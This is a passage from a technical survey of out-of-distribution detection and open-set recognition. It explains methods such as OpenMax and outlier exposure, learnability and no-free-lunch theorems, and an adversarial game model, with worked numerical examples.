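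Newer scores continue to improve results on standard benchmarks. Pasarkar and Dieng measure how much a new image would increase the diversity of each known class. For example, an airplane would add much more diversity to a varied set of cats than another tabby would. Their score often gave the best results with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet as targets, even when they calculated it from 1% of the training images. The score still depends on image features, so a dog whose features match those of cats would add little diversity and be scored as normal.

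Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally helps and that detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, but they argue that these results do not carry over reliably to other outliers. A user who knows roughly which outliers to expect can test whether a score detects them, but knowing this requires at least some information that the training data lack.

### Open-set recognition and its three errors

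In open-set recognition, a classifier must also reject inputs from unknown classes. *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) describes the usual procedure in applications such as face recognition. The system compares a new image with a prototype of each known person, which is a stored example or average. If the similarity to the closest prototype is above a threshold, the system gives the image that person's name. Otherwise, it reports the person as unknown.

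The system can err by accepting a stranger as a known person, rejecting a known person, or confusing one known person with another. The first two errors correspond to misses and false alarms in outlier detection, and the third is an ordinary classification error. A blurred photograph of a known person can cause a false alarm because it may be far from every prototype.

### Open-space risk

Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013), in *Toward Open Set Recognition*, gave open-set recognition its formal definition. They call the region far from all known data "open space". A classifier has no evidence for assigning a known label there, so they penalize it for doing so. For a single target class, let f(x) be 1 if the classifier accepts x and 0 if it rejects x. The open-space risk is

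R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx

O is the open space, and S is a large ball containing both O and the target training examples. The ratio is the share of the accepted region that lies in open space. It depends only on volume, so it requires no outliers.

Minimizing this risk alone would favour a very small accepted region. Scheirer and colleagues therefore add the error on the training data, R_E, which covers the target class and any other known classes:

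minimize R_O(f) + λ R_E(f)

A larger λ gives more weight to errors on known data. Suppose there is one measurement, S runs from 0 to 100, and the analyst counts everything outside the interval from 3 to 7 as open space. The other known class lies below 3. 90% of the target samples lie between 3 and 7, and the rest are scattered between 7 and 8. In the table, R_E is the share of target samples that the rule rejects.

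| Accepted region | R_O | R_E | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 7 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Everything above 3 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The first rule is best when λ is 1, and the second when λ is 3. The bottom row corresponds to an ordinary two-class boundary, which makes no errors on the known data, but 93 of the 97 units it accepts are in open space. That share would approach 100% as S increased.

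Scheirer and colleagues' 1-vs-set machine adds a second boundary parallel to the flat boundary of a linear SVM and accepts only inputs between the two. This removes a large part of the open space, but when inputs have two or more measurements, the slab between the boundaries still extends without limit parallel to them.

An SVM with a Gaussian kernel can limit the inputs it accepts to a bounded region. Far from the training data, all its kernel values are close to zero, so its decision depends only on a constant term. If that constant is negative, the SVM rejects every sufficiently distant input.

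Open-space risk resembles the volume that one-class classifiers minimize, and it depends on the scale of measurement in the same way. Scheirer and colleagues justify using volume by the principle of indifference, which treats all labels as equally likely where there is no evidence. They present their formula as only one possible definition of open-space risk.

### OpenMax step by step

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) applied this idea to neural networks. Its method, OpenMax, replaces softmax with a layer that can also give probability to an "unknown" class. OpenMax uses all the logits of an image together, which the paper calls the image's activation vector.

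They chose this vector because related classes tend to have high values together. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces high values for other sharks and for whales, but not for baseballs. "Fooling" images, which researchers construct to get a confident label while looking like nothing in particular, often produce a high value for one class without this pattern of high values for related classes.

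With minor differences, Bendale and Boult and *MetaMax* (2022) describe the method as follows:

1. For each class, average the activation vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure the distance from each of these images to its class average.
3. Fit a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances in each class.
4. For a new image, take the few classes with the highest activations. Use the Weibull distributions to estimate how abnormal the image's distance from each class average is.
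5. Reduce those activations according to the estimates, and give the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class.
6. Apply softmax to all the activations, including the new one. Reject the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a threshold.

Suppose an image's activations for airplane, cat and truck are 1, 3 and 8, and, for simplicity, that OpenMax revises only the highest one. The image is so far from the average truck that the Weibull distribution gives a 75% probability that it is an outlier. OpenMax therefore moves 75% of the truck activation, or 6 units, to "unknown".

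| | Airplane | Cat | Truck | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation | 1 | 3 | 8 | none |
| Softmax probability | 0.1% | 0.7% | 99.2% | none |
| Revised activation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| OpenMax probability | 0.6% | 4.6% | 1.7% | 93.0% |

In tests on ImageNet, OpenMax handled a mixture of known, unknown and fooling images better than a threshold on softmax probabilities. Bendale and Boult also prove that OpenMax has bounded open-space risk, because the probability it assigns to a known class falls as an input gets farther from that class's average.

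The bound applies to the distance between activation vectors, so it does not limit how different two photographs can be. Because the dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment were near the cats in feature space, a method like OpenMax would have been unlikely to reject them. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that an unfamiliar species of shark may likewise have an activation vector too close to a known shark's for OpenMax to reject it, which is why they also keep the threshold on uncertainty.

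More recent methods still struggle with unknown classes that resemble known ones. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) add random noise to a trained network's weights and measure how much its predictions change. Further classifiers then re-examine the inputs that this test accepts. The method outperformed earlier ones on most measures across three datasets. Although the network was not trained on the unknown classes, Zhao and colleagues chose the method's settings using a validation set that included a fifth of the samples from those classes.

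### Better classifiers are usually better at rejection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that networks that were better at separating their known classes also tended to be better at recognizing other inputs as unfamiliar. They trained networks on some of the classes in several standard image collections and used the remaining classes as outliers. Closed-set accuracy, the share of known-class images that a network labels correctly, had a correlation of 0.95 with the AUROC for detecting outliers.

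They repeated the comparison with many kinds of network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using two sets of 1,000 other classes as outliers. The correlation was 0.88 for outlier classes similar in meaning to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 for both sets.

Vaze and colleagues tested whether improving a classifier improves rejection, since a correlation alone would not show this. They trained the baseline for longer, varied the training images more and used other standard techniques for raising accuracy. They also used the highest logit as the score instead of the highest probability. The improved baseline set new records on four of six benchmarks, and the gap between it and a more elaborate open-set method became negligible.

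Their theoretical explanation relies on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it is right 80% of the time when it gives a probability of 80%, and likewise for other probabilities. More accurate networks might be better calibrated, which would make low confidence a better sign of an error. Any known label given to an outlier is an error, so low confidence would also be a better sign of an outlier. But calibration on target data does not determine how a network will behave on inputs outside that distribution. The explanation is plausible for outliers that resemble difficult target images, but weaker for others.

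The ResNet-18 that confused dogs with cats was 95% accurate on an easy task, so accuracy alone is not enough. A network that distinguishes 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, has to learn much more detailed features, which are more likely to reveal an unfamiliar animal. This suggests that accuracy helps most when the known classes are varied and hard to tell apart.

The number of unknown classes is also a poor guide to difficulty. Scheirer and colleagues proposed a measure called openness:

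openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (test classes + target classes))

Openness depends on the numbers of known and unknown classes but not on how similar they are. If a classifier learns six classes and the test has those six and four others, openness is 1 − √(12/16), or 13%. With 20 known classes and 180 others, it is 57%. Vaze and colleagues found that performance varied more with which classes were unknown than with openness.

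### What large-scale pretraining changes

Pretraining on a large, varied collection gives a network features that its target classes alone would not require. Li and colleagues' results on Textures, with ImageNet as the target, give an idea of the improvement:

| Network | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, highest logit |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, trained on ImageNet | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ViT-L/14, pretrained with CLIP | 54.3% | 44.1% |
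| ViT-G/14, pretrained with DINOv2 | 48.0% | 34.4% |

The bottom two networks are much larger than the first and were trained on images collected at internet scale, so the table does not separate the effect of size from that of data. Near outliers remained difficult. Even with the largest network's features, the Oracle's error on ImageNet-OOD exceeded 5%, and the best ordinary detector did considerably worse.

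Some of the improvement comes from pretraining on data that included the outliers. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that detection generally improved with ImageNet accuracy, but varied more among networks with accuracies above about 75%. Networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection that includes the ImageNet-OOD images, were much better at detecting ImageNet-OOD than others of similar accuracy. Vaze and colleagues noticed a similar exception, a vision transformer whose pretraining data included the supposedly unseen classes.

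A network that learned about dogs during pretraining will probably be better at keeping them out of a cat class, which is an advantage for users. But the result is misleading for a researcher who wants to know how the detector would handle a class for which nobody has collected data.

### Vision-language models and the meaning of "unseen"

Vision-language models such as CLIP learn from hundreds of millions of images paired with text. One part turns an image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a phrase. To classify an image, a user lists the names of the target classes, and the model picks the name whose numbers are most similar to the image's. *Cross-modal Proxy Evolving for OOD Detection with Vision-Language Models* (2026) studies outlier detection in this setting, with no training images or labels from the target domain.

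Softmax causes the same problem here. Suppose the listed names are "dog" and "cat", and a photograph of a fox has similarities of 0.25 and 0.22 to them. CLIP typically multiplies similarities by about 100 before applying softmax, so the difference becomes 3 and "dog" gets a probability of 95%. Adding "fox" to the list would solve the problem for foxes, but whoever writes the list would have to anticipate them.

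*Unseen* can now mean two things. *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025), a survey, defines target data by the list of candidate categories. An input can be missing from that list and still be familiar from pretraining, as these examples for a list of "dog" and "cat" show:

| Input | On the list? | Common in pretraining data? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph of a giraffe | no | yes |
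| Dog seen through a thermal camera | yes | probably not |
| Machine part designed last month | no | no |

The giraffe is an outlier, but the model has probably learned features that distinguish it from cats and dogs. The thermal image is a target input that the model may reject because it looks unusual. The machine part is closest to the original problem, since neither the user's list nor the pretraining data covers it.

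*OODBench* (2026) argues that the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data has become "ill-defined" for these models. Their training data cover an open-ended range of concepts, so nobody can verify that a category was absent. This is a serious problem for tests that claim to use unseen classes. It matters less for deciding what to reject, because a classifier for dogs and cats should reject a giraffe whether or not giraffes appeared in its pretraining data.

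Pretraining has done less for some specialized data. Bakhtiarvand, Boult and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*, tested seven scores on recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They began with a model pretrained on about 10,000 unlabelled recordings and trained it further on common types of epileptic seizure. The outliers were either four rare types or a common type that they had left out of this further training. The table gives the average AUROC for four of the scores:

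| Score | Rare seizure types | Common type left out |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Energy | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The top scores differed by about as much as repeated runs did, so the table does not show which is best. The classifier was only 55% to 74% accurate on the known types, and Vaze and colleagues' findings suggest that such a classifier would be poor at rejecting unknown ones. Two of the common types are also catch-all categories for seizures without clear distinguishing signs, which makes them hard to separate from other types.

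Even these modest results may overstate how well the scores detect new seizure types. Patients with the rare types never appeared in the further training, so a score could reflect an unfamiliar patient rather than an unfamiliar seizure type. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues could check this only for the two largest common types. For one of them, energy had an AUROC of 0.60 on new patients but 0.51 on patients whose other seizures had been in the training data.

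## What can be guaranteed without outlier samples

Held-out target data can guarantee a false alarm rate but not a miss rate, so any guarantee about misses requires an assumption about the outliers. Theorists have studied which assumptions are sufficient and how badly a detector can perform without them. One limit applies even when the target and outlier distributions are both known exactly.

### The limit set by overlap

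Let P be the distribution of target inputs, Q the distribution of outliers, and R the set of inputs that a detector rejects. The false alarm rate is P(R) and the miss rate is 1 − Q(R), so

false alarm rate + miss rate = 1 − (Q(R) − P(R)) ≥ 1 − TV(P, Q)

TV(P, Q) is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no inputs in common. The limit, 1 − TV, equals their overlap, which is the sum over all inputs of the smaller of the two probabilities.

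Suppose a factory checks parts by weight alone:

| Weight | Share of targets | Share of outliers | Smaller share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Medium | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Heavy | 20% | 30% | 20% |
| Very heavy | 0% | 60% | 0% |

The overlap is 30%, so no rule based on weight alone can bring the sum of the false alarm rate and the miss rate below 30%. Rejecting heavy and very heavy parts reaches this limit, with a false alarm rate of 20% and a miss rate of 10%. Rejecting only very heavy parts gives a false alarm rate of 0% and a miss rate of 40%. A second measurement, such as length, might separate the heavy targets from the heavy outliers.

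The best rule also depends on π, the share of inputs that are outliers, and a sample of targets contains no information about π. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, weight the two error rates by how common each group is, so the total error is (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × miss rate. If half the parts are outliers, the lowest possible total is 15%, and the factory reaches it by rejecting heavy and very heavy parts. If 10% are outliers, the lowest possible total is 4%, and the factory reaches it by rejecting only the very heavy parts.

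Overlap between targets and outliers also complicates open-set recognition. Suppose inputs from two known classes and from the outliers all look alike, and their shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. A system that first decides between target and outlier will accept everything, because 60% of inputs are targets. It then has to guess the class, so it is wrong 70% of the time. Rejecting everything would be wrong only 60% of the time. If targets and outliers do not overlap, checking for outliers first does not cause this extra error.

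### A definition of learnability

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, ask when an algorithm can learn to detect outliers from target data alone. They define a domain as a pair of distributions, one for targets and one for outliers, and a domain space as the set of pairs the engineer assumes might occur. The algorithm may use this assumption, but its only data are n samples from the target distribution.

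Detection is learnable if some algorithm satisfies

average error of the learned detector − error of the best available detector ≤ ε(n)

for every pair in the domain space, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The "available" detectors are those the engineer is considering, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The definition does not require zero error, only that the learned detector eventually does about as well as the best one.

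Without restrictions on the pairs, this is impossible, because the same targets can occur with different outliers. Suppose targets follow the standard normal distribution, N(0, 1), and half of all inputs are outliers. If the outliers follow N(2, 1), the best rule rejects values above 1 and has an error of 15.9%. If they follow N(−2, 1), the best rule rejects values below −1 and has the same error. The training data contain only targets, so they cannot be used to determine which rule is better. The best compromise rejects values more than about 1.34 from zero and has an error of 21.7% in either case, almost six percentage points higher. More target data would not remove this difference.

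Fang and colleagues prove that unrestricted detection is unlearnable whenever the engineer has at least two different accept-or-reject rules to choose from. The same is true when performance is measured by AUROC, whenever two of the available scoring functions rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

Overlap is a bigger problem when π is unknown, because the best rule may change with π, as it did in the factory. Fang and colleagues show that, for a single target class and detectors built from standard neural networks, one overlapping pair in the domain space makes learning impossible if π can take any value.

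They also find that if there are only finitely many possible target distributions and inputs are bounded, detection is learnable exactly when the pairs of target and outlier distributions are "compatible". This means that, for each target distribution, a single detector comes close to both the lowest available false alarm rate and the lowest available miss rate against every permitted outlier distribution. Under this condition, the detector can be learned without knowing which of the permitted outliers will arrive.

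A natural assumption is that targets and outliers have no inputs in common. For detectors based on fully connected networks, including those that use softmax or energy scores, this is enough for a guarantee only if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is sufficiently large.

When the set of possible inputs is finite, an algorithm can accept exactly the inputs in its training sample. It never misses an outlier, and its false alarm rate approaches zero as the sample grows to include nearly every target. This could work for a list of 50 valid product codes. The set of possible CIFAR-10 images is also finite, but it has 256^3,072 (about 10^7,398) members, so a detector that accepted only its training photographs would reject practically every new one.

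### Sample sizes known and unknown in advance

Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two versions of learnability. In uniform learning, the desired accuracy and confidence determine a sample size that is large enough for every permitted pair. In non-uniform learning, the algorithm can keep collecting samples until it has enough, and the number may depend on the target distribution. A target class with 3,000 varieties, for example, may need far more samples than one with three. An engineer who does not know the number of varieties cannot set the sample size in advance, but may still be able to tell when to stop. (Their printed definition of the 0-1 loss has an equals sign where it needs a "not equal" sign. Taken literally, it would count correct answers as errors.)

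Non-uniform learning is a weaker requirement, but separate classes do not guarantee even that. Suppose targets are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After any finite sample, nearly every value is still unseen. The outliers might all take one of those unseen values, with no targets in a tiny gap around it. The training sample would almost certainly look the same with or without the gap.

Let a be the average probability that the algorithm accepts an unseen value between 0 and 1. If there is no gap, the algorithm rejects a share 1 − a of the targets, which adds (1 − π)(1 − a) to the total error. If there is a gap, the outlier could be at a value that the algorithm accepts with probability at least a, which adds at least πa. Raising a reduces the first term and increases the second. Both equal π(1 − π) when a = 1 − π, so the larger is always at least π(1 − π).

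If 10% of inputs are outliers, this lower limit is 9%. Accepting every input would give an error of 10%, so in the worst case an algorithm can do little better than no detector. Fang and colleagues had conjectured that detection is learnable if ordinary classification is learnable with the same rules and if one of those rules is nearly best for both targets and outliers. The proof also shows that this conjecture is false.

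### The no-free-lunch theorem

In ordinary machine learning, a "no free lunch" theorem shows that no algorithm can learn every possible rule from a limited sample. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a version for outlier detection. It applies if the permitted pairs can divide arbitrarily large sets of inputs between targets and outliers in every possible way, and can distribute probability freely within each group. No algorithm with a fixed sample size can then guarantee an average error below

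min{π, (1 − π)/2}

An example with 300 kinds of part illustrates the proof. Suppose 200 kinds, chosen at random, are targets and the other 100 are outliers, with every kind equally common within its group. A sample of 100 target parts contains at most 100 kinds, so at least 100 target kinds and all 100 outlier kinds are still unseen, and the sample gives no way to tell the two groups apart. A classifier that accepts all the unseen kinds misses every outlier, which gives an error of π. A classifier that rejects them all rejects at least half the targets, which gives an error of at least (1 − π)/2. Accepting only some of the unseen kinds does no better on average.

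If half the inputs are outliers, the lower limit on the error is 25%. If 10% are outliers, the limit is 10%, the same error as accepting everything. A sample of 10,000 would easily be enough for the problem with 300 kinds, but the permitted pairs also include one with 30,000 kinds. The theorem therefore rules out uniform learning, but it does not rule out an algorithm that can keep sampling.

### Accepting only what no outlier could produce

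To get positive results, Garov and Chaudhuri start from a very cautious rule. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of inputs it can produce. Given a sample S, the rule accepts

∩ (complement of the support of Q), over all permitted pairs (P, Q) for which S lies in the support of P

The engineer lists every permitted pair that could have produced the sample and accepts only inputs that none of the listed outlier distributions could produce. If the assumptions are correct, the miss rate is zero, but the false alarm rate may not fall to zero as the sample grows.

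Suppose every outlier is more than 0.3 from every possible target, and the sample contains targets at 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.9. Anything within 0.3 of one of these targets cannot be an outlier, so the algorithm can safely accept values from 0.7 to 2.2. It would reject a target at 2.5 until the sample included a target within 0.3 of it.

The table gives their results. Every row also assumes that targets and outliers have no inputs in common.

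| Further assumption | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | no | no |
| Minimum gap of known size | yes | if the target class has a known maximum extent |
| Smooth density for targets or for outliers | yes | if the target class has a known maximum extent |
| Convex target region | no, with two or more measurements | no, with two or more measurements |
| Convex target region, and targets have a density | yes | no, with two or more measurements, even with a known maximum extent |

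A "no" means that an algorithm cannot succeed for every pair that meets the assumption, though it may succeed for some of them.

A minimum gap means that every outlier differs from every target by at least some known amount. A food laboratory could assume, for instance, that any fraud worth committing would shift some reading by at least 5 units. The gap may also be defined on the features of a neural network rather than on the raw measurements. A maximum extent limits how far apart two targets can be. An engineer may know this limit from the product's specifications. Without it, the target class could consist of any number of widely separated groups, and the no-free-lunch theorem would apply.

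Smoothness means that a density f cannot change abruptly:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C × |x − y|^γ

The engineer has to know the smoothness constants C and γ. If the target density is smooth and zero wherever outliers occur, it must also be low near them. With C = 2 and γ = 1, for example, it is at most 0.02 at a distance of 0.01 from an outlier. An algorithm can therefore accept regions where target samples are common enough. If the outlier density is smooth instead, few outliers can be very close to a target, so the algorithm can accept a small area around each target sample.

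Measurements that depend on many small influences often have a smooth density. The size distribution of sieved parts, however, may stop abruptly at the width of the mesh. An outlier density is not smooth if a fault always produces exactly the same reading.

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. If the targets form a convex region, any blend of two targets is also a target, so the algorithm can accept everything that lies between its samples. Samples containing a chlorinated solvent may come close to this, since a blend of two such samples also contains one and its spectrum is roughly a weighted average of theirs. Apples and pears together do not, because a point halfway between an apple and a pear need not be either fruit.

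This still fails if most targets are on the edge of the region. Garov and Chaudhuri give the example of a disc with nearly all its probability on the circle around it. A point on a circle never lies between other points on that circle, so the area between the samples contains almost none of the future targets. Requiring a density rules this out, because a density gives zero probability to a boundary with no volume. Real data can violate the requirement, for example if a sensor often gives its maximum reading.

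### How many samples the guarantee needs

The proof for a minimum gap gives a sample size. Let τ be the gap, R the maximum extent of the target class, and d the number of measurements. The algorithm divides the space around the targets into cubes so small that the gap covers their diagonal. Once a target sample lands in a cube, no outlier can be in that cube, so the algorithm can accept all of it. The number of cubes is at most M = (2√d × R/τ)^d, and

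N = (M/ε) × ln(M/ε)

samples are enough to keep the false alarm rate below ε, with a probability of at least 1 − ε.

Suppose the target class is five times as wide as the gap and ε is 5%. With two measurements, M is 200 and the formula gives about 33,000 samples. With ten measurements, M is 10^15 and the formula gives about 7.5 × 10^17. A target class that occupies only a few of the cubes would need far fewer samples, but the engineer cannot rely on that when choosing the number of samples in advance.

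Another positive result from Fang and colleagues assumes that outliers are not packed too tightly. In an equal mixture of normal inputs and outliers, the combined density must lie between 1/b and b, for some constant b, throughout a space of finite volume. The available detectors must also include one that makes no errors, and must not be flexible enough to fit every possible division of the inputs.

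As with minimum-volume sets, an upper limit on the outlier density limits the miss rate, though such a limit is hard to justify without outlier samples. Suppose b is 2, so the target density is at least 1 wherever targets occur and the outlier density is never above 4. A learned region that leaves out 1% of targets leaves out a volume of at most 0.01. If the learned region is no larger than the true one, it wrongly includes a volume of at most 0.01, which contains at most 4% of outliers.

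### A game against an opponent

An intruder or a fraudster may choose inputs that a detector accepts. El-Yaniv and Nisenson model this as a game. The defender knows the target distribution P exactly, so sample size is not an issue, and chooses how often to reject each possible input while keeping the false alarm rate at or below δ. The opponent knows both P and the detector, and then chooses the outlier distribution Q to maximize the miss rate.

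If the opponent can choose any outlier distribution, a deterministic detector can miss every outlier. It has to accept some input, because rejecting them all would give a false alarm rate of 100%, and the opponent can use that input every time. A randomized detector can ignore the input and reject with probability δ, the permitted false alarm rate, which gives a miss rate of 1 − δ whatever the opponent does. No detector can guarantee a lower miss rate, because the opponent could make the outlier distribution Q equal to the target distribution P, and the detector would then reject outliers no more often than targets. If δ is 5%, the lowest miss rate that can be guaranteed is 95%.

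Useful guarantees therefore need limits on the opponent, and those limits affect which inputs the defender should reject. In one of El-Yaniv and Nisenson's examples, there are three possible events with target probabilities P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85), and δ is 0.1. These could be three typing patterns of a legitimate computer user. A deterministic detector can reject either of the two rarer patterns but not both, since that would give a false alarm rate of 15%. Suppose the opponent's only option is Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97):

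| Rejected pattern | False alarm rate | Outliers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Rarest | 6% | 1% |
| Second rarest | 9% | 2% |
| Most common, 11.8% of the time | 10% | 11.4% |

Rejecting the rarest pattern is the worse of the two deterministic choices, both here and against any set of intruders who all use the second pattern more often than the first by at least some fixed amount. The randomized rule in the bottom row, calculated from the same figures, does best because the most common pattern is the only one that the intruder uses more often than the legitimate user. An intruder who had watched the user and copied their usual behaviour might act this way.

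Rejecting low-density inputs is the best deterministic strategy in the worst case if the opponent's options meet two conditions:

- Whenever the opponent can favour the more common of two events, they can also favour the rarer one by at least as much, without changing the probabilities of other events.
- If two events are equally common among targets, the opponent can swap the probabilities that they give to them.

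The example breaks the first condition, because the opponent can favour the second pattern over the first but not the reverse. For continuous measurements, a similar condition compares regions that contain equal shares of the targets. If the opponent can favour the region with the smaller volume, they must also be able to favour the larger one by at least as much. Under this condition, the minimum-volume set is the best region for a deterministic detector to accept.

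This justifies minimum-volume sets under a broader assumption than evenly spread outliers, but even the best rule can perform very poorly. If the opponent is unrestricted, both conditions hold, yet low-density rejection misses every outlier, as does every other deterministic rule.

### Opponents who must differ from the target class

El-Yaniv and Nisenson also consider opponents whose distribution Q must differ from P by a minimum amount. They measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D(Q‖P), which is large if Q often produces events that are rare under P. Setting a minimum for D(P‖Q) would be ineffective, because an opponent can make it infinite by never producing one of the events that occur under P.

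They show how to find the best randomized detector with a linear program, a standard method for maximizing a quantity under linear constraints. The calculation is manageable because the opponent's best response needs at most two events, unless the detector's weakest point is fully exposed.

For the three typing patterns, suppose the divergence must be at least 1 bit. An opponent who combines the most common pattern with the rarest must use the rarest at least 46% of the time. Combining the most common pattern with the second rarest requires at least 54% of the latter. With δ still at 0.1, the linear program gives these results:

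| Detector | Guaranteed share of outliers caught |
|---|---|
| Any deterministic detector | 0% |
| Reject every pattern 10% of the time | 10% |
| Reject the rarest 73% of the time, the second rarest 62% and the most common never | 34% |

The deterministic detector fails because it can reject only one of the two rare patterns, so the opponent uses the other. A randomized detector can reject each of them some of the time. However, in the game the opponent gets only one attempt. An opponent who is rejected 73% of the time has about a 61% chance of getting through at least once in three independent attempts.

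A minimum divergence does not always help. In another of their examples, 16 events each have a probability of 5%, and one has a probability of 20%. Even with a minimum divergence of 3 bits, the best detector does no better than rejecting at random. The 16 rare events together make up 80% of the target distribution, so the defender cannot reject them often without too many false alarms.

The defender also has to know the minimum divergence. El-Yaniv and Nisenson suggest that designers of a biometric system could estimate it by measuring how much people differ from one another. A few outliers, if available, could also help. Both methods use information about non-targets, but they need less of it than training an ordinary two-class classifier would.

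### Worst cases and ordinary outliers

A worst-case theorem shows that every detector does badly against some permitted outlier distribution, but not that this distribution is common. A pump's faults, for example, do not depend on where the detector's training sample has gaps, so they may be much easier to detect than the worst case. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data have helpful properties, such as a gap between the groups, and because nobody is choosing the outliers to defeat the detector. They propose studying average cases instead, which would still require assuming which outlier distributions are likely.

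A classifier can still be useful when the problem is not learnable. In the example with outliers drawn from N(2, 1) or N(−2, 1), the compromise rule has an error of 21.7%, compared with 50% for accepting everything. It fails the definition only because its error never falls to the 15.9% that would be possible if the engineer knew where the outliers were.

The positive theorems call for equal caution because their guarantees apply only when their assumptions hold. More target data can help test whether the target class is convex, how far it extends and whether its density looks smooth, but it cannot show that outliers stay at least τ away from targets or that the two never have identical inputs. If an engineer assumes a gap of 0.3 and the real gap is 0.1, the detector may miss many outliers even with a very low false alarm rate on held-out targets.

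A gap between outliers and the target class is most plausible for far outliers. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector approaches the best possible performance if there is a gap and the input space is closed and bounded. Near outliers may overlap with the target class, and Fang and colleagues call it an open question whether such outliers can be detected. The smoothness results of Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer this question, because they hold for outliers right up to the edge of the target region, but not inside it.

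The worst case matters most when someone can study the detector and try again, as with intruders and food fraud. For accidental outliers, an engineer may reasonably accept a weaker assumption, or look for evidence about the outliers in unlabelled data from deployment. These theorems assume the algorithm cannot use such data.

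## Training on stand-in outliers

The ideal outlier score is the ratio of outlier density to target density, q(x)/p(x), but target data contain no information about q. Engineers therefore often train the detector to distinguish target data from stand-in outliers.

Suppose half the training examples are targets with density p(x) and half are stand-ins with density s(x). A network that learns to separate them well will estimate the probability that an input x is a stand-in as about s(x)/(s(x) + p(x)). This probability ranks inputs in the same order as s(x)/p(x), so the detector is nearly ideal if the stand-ins have the same distribution as the real outliers. If the stand-ins cover the space evenly, s(x) is constant and the detector only tests whether p(x) is low. Using any other stand-ins replaces the assumption that outliers are evenly spread with a different guess about where outliers occur.

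### Outlier exposure, energy fine-tuning and the extra class

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained classifiers to be uncertain about stand-ins. In their method, outlier exposure, a classifier with K classes minimizes

average of −log p_y(x) over target inputs + λ × average of −(1/K) Σ log p_k(x′) over stand-ins

Here p_k is the probability the network assigns to class k, and y is the correct class of a target input x. The first term is the usual training loss. The second term is lowest when the network divides its probability equally among the K classes for a stand-in x′. Hendrycks and colleagues set the weight λ to 0.5 for images and 1 for text. After training, the detector rejects inputs whose highest class probability is low.

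For example, a network trained to classify airplanes, cats and trucks might give an image of a dog probabilities of 0.7%, 97.6% and 1.8%. If the dog is a stand-in, its penalty is 3.02, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities. Lowering the network's confidence on both dogs and cats would reduce the penalty but raise the first part of the loss. Training therefore favors learning what distinguishes dogs from cats, which the original three-class task did not.

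Energy fine-tuning adds a penalty that pushes the energy score down for target inputs and up for stand-ins:

max(0, E(x) − m_in)² for each target input, and max(0, m_out − E(x′))² for each stand-in

If m_in is −8 and m_out is −4, a target input with an energy of −7 has a penalty of 1, and a stand-in with an energy of −6 has a penalty of 4. A target at −9 and a stand-in at −2 have no penalty. In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) applied the method to a classifier of apple leaf diseases. Shah set the limits to the median energies that the original classifier gave to held-out leaves and held-out stand-ins, because limits chosen for one network may not suit another.

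A third method adds an extra class, "other", and gives every stand-in that label. The outlier score is the probability of the extra class. Softmax can now assign probability outside the known classes, but the network learns to recognize "other" only from the stand-ins. Hendrycks and colleagues found that classifiers with such a class detected outliers less well than ordinary classifiers trained with outlier exposure.

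Density models can also use stand-ins. If L(x) is the negative log-likelihood of x, the added penalty for a target input x and a stand-in x′ is

max(0, m + L(x) − L(x′))

The penalty is zero once the stand-in's negative log-likelihood exceeds the target's by at least the margin m. Hendrycks and colleagues applied this penalty to PixelCNN++ with CIFAR-10 as the target. The AUROC rose from 0.158 to 0.758 on images of house numbers and from 0.524 to 0.685 on CIFAR-100.

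### Noise and generated images

Random numbers are the easiest stand-ins to generate. They can work when each input has few measurements, because a modest number of points can then surround the target class. But with images, a network can learn to reject random static without learning anything about objects. Hendrycks and colleagues also tried adding noise to target images, but the classifier quickly memorized the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new outliers.

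Kimin Lee and others developed a method that generates stand-ins near the classifier's decision boundary. It uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The classifier trains at the same time and learns to have low confidence in the generated images. Hendrycks and colleagues compared this method with an ordinary classifier, then trained the GAN-assisted classifier further on real photographs. The table gives the average AUROC:

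| Target | No stand-ins | Generated images | Generated images, then photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.881 | 0.896 | 0.972 |
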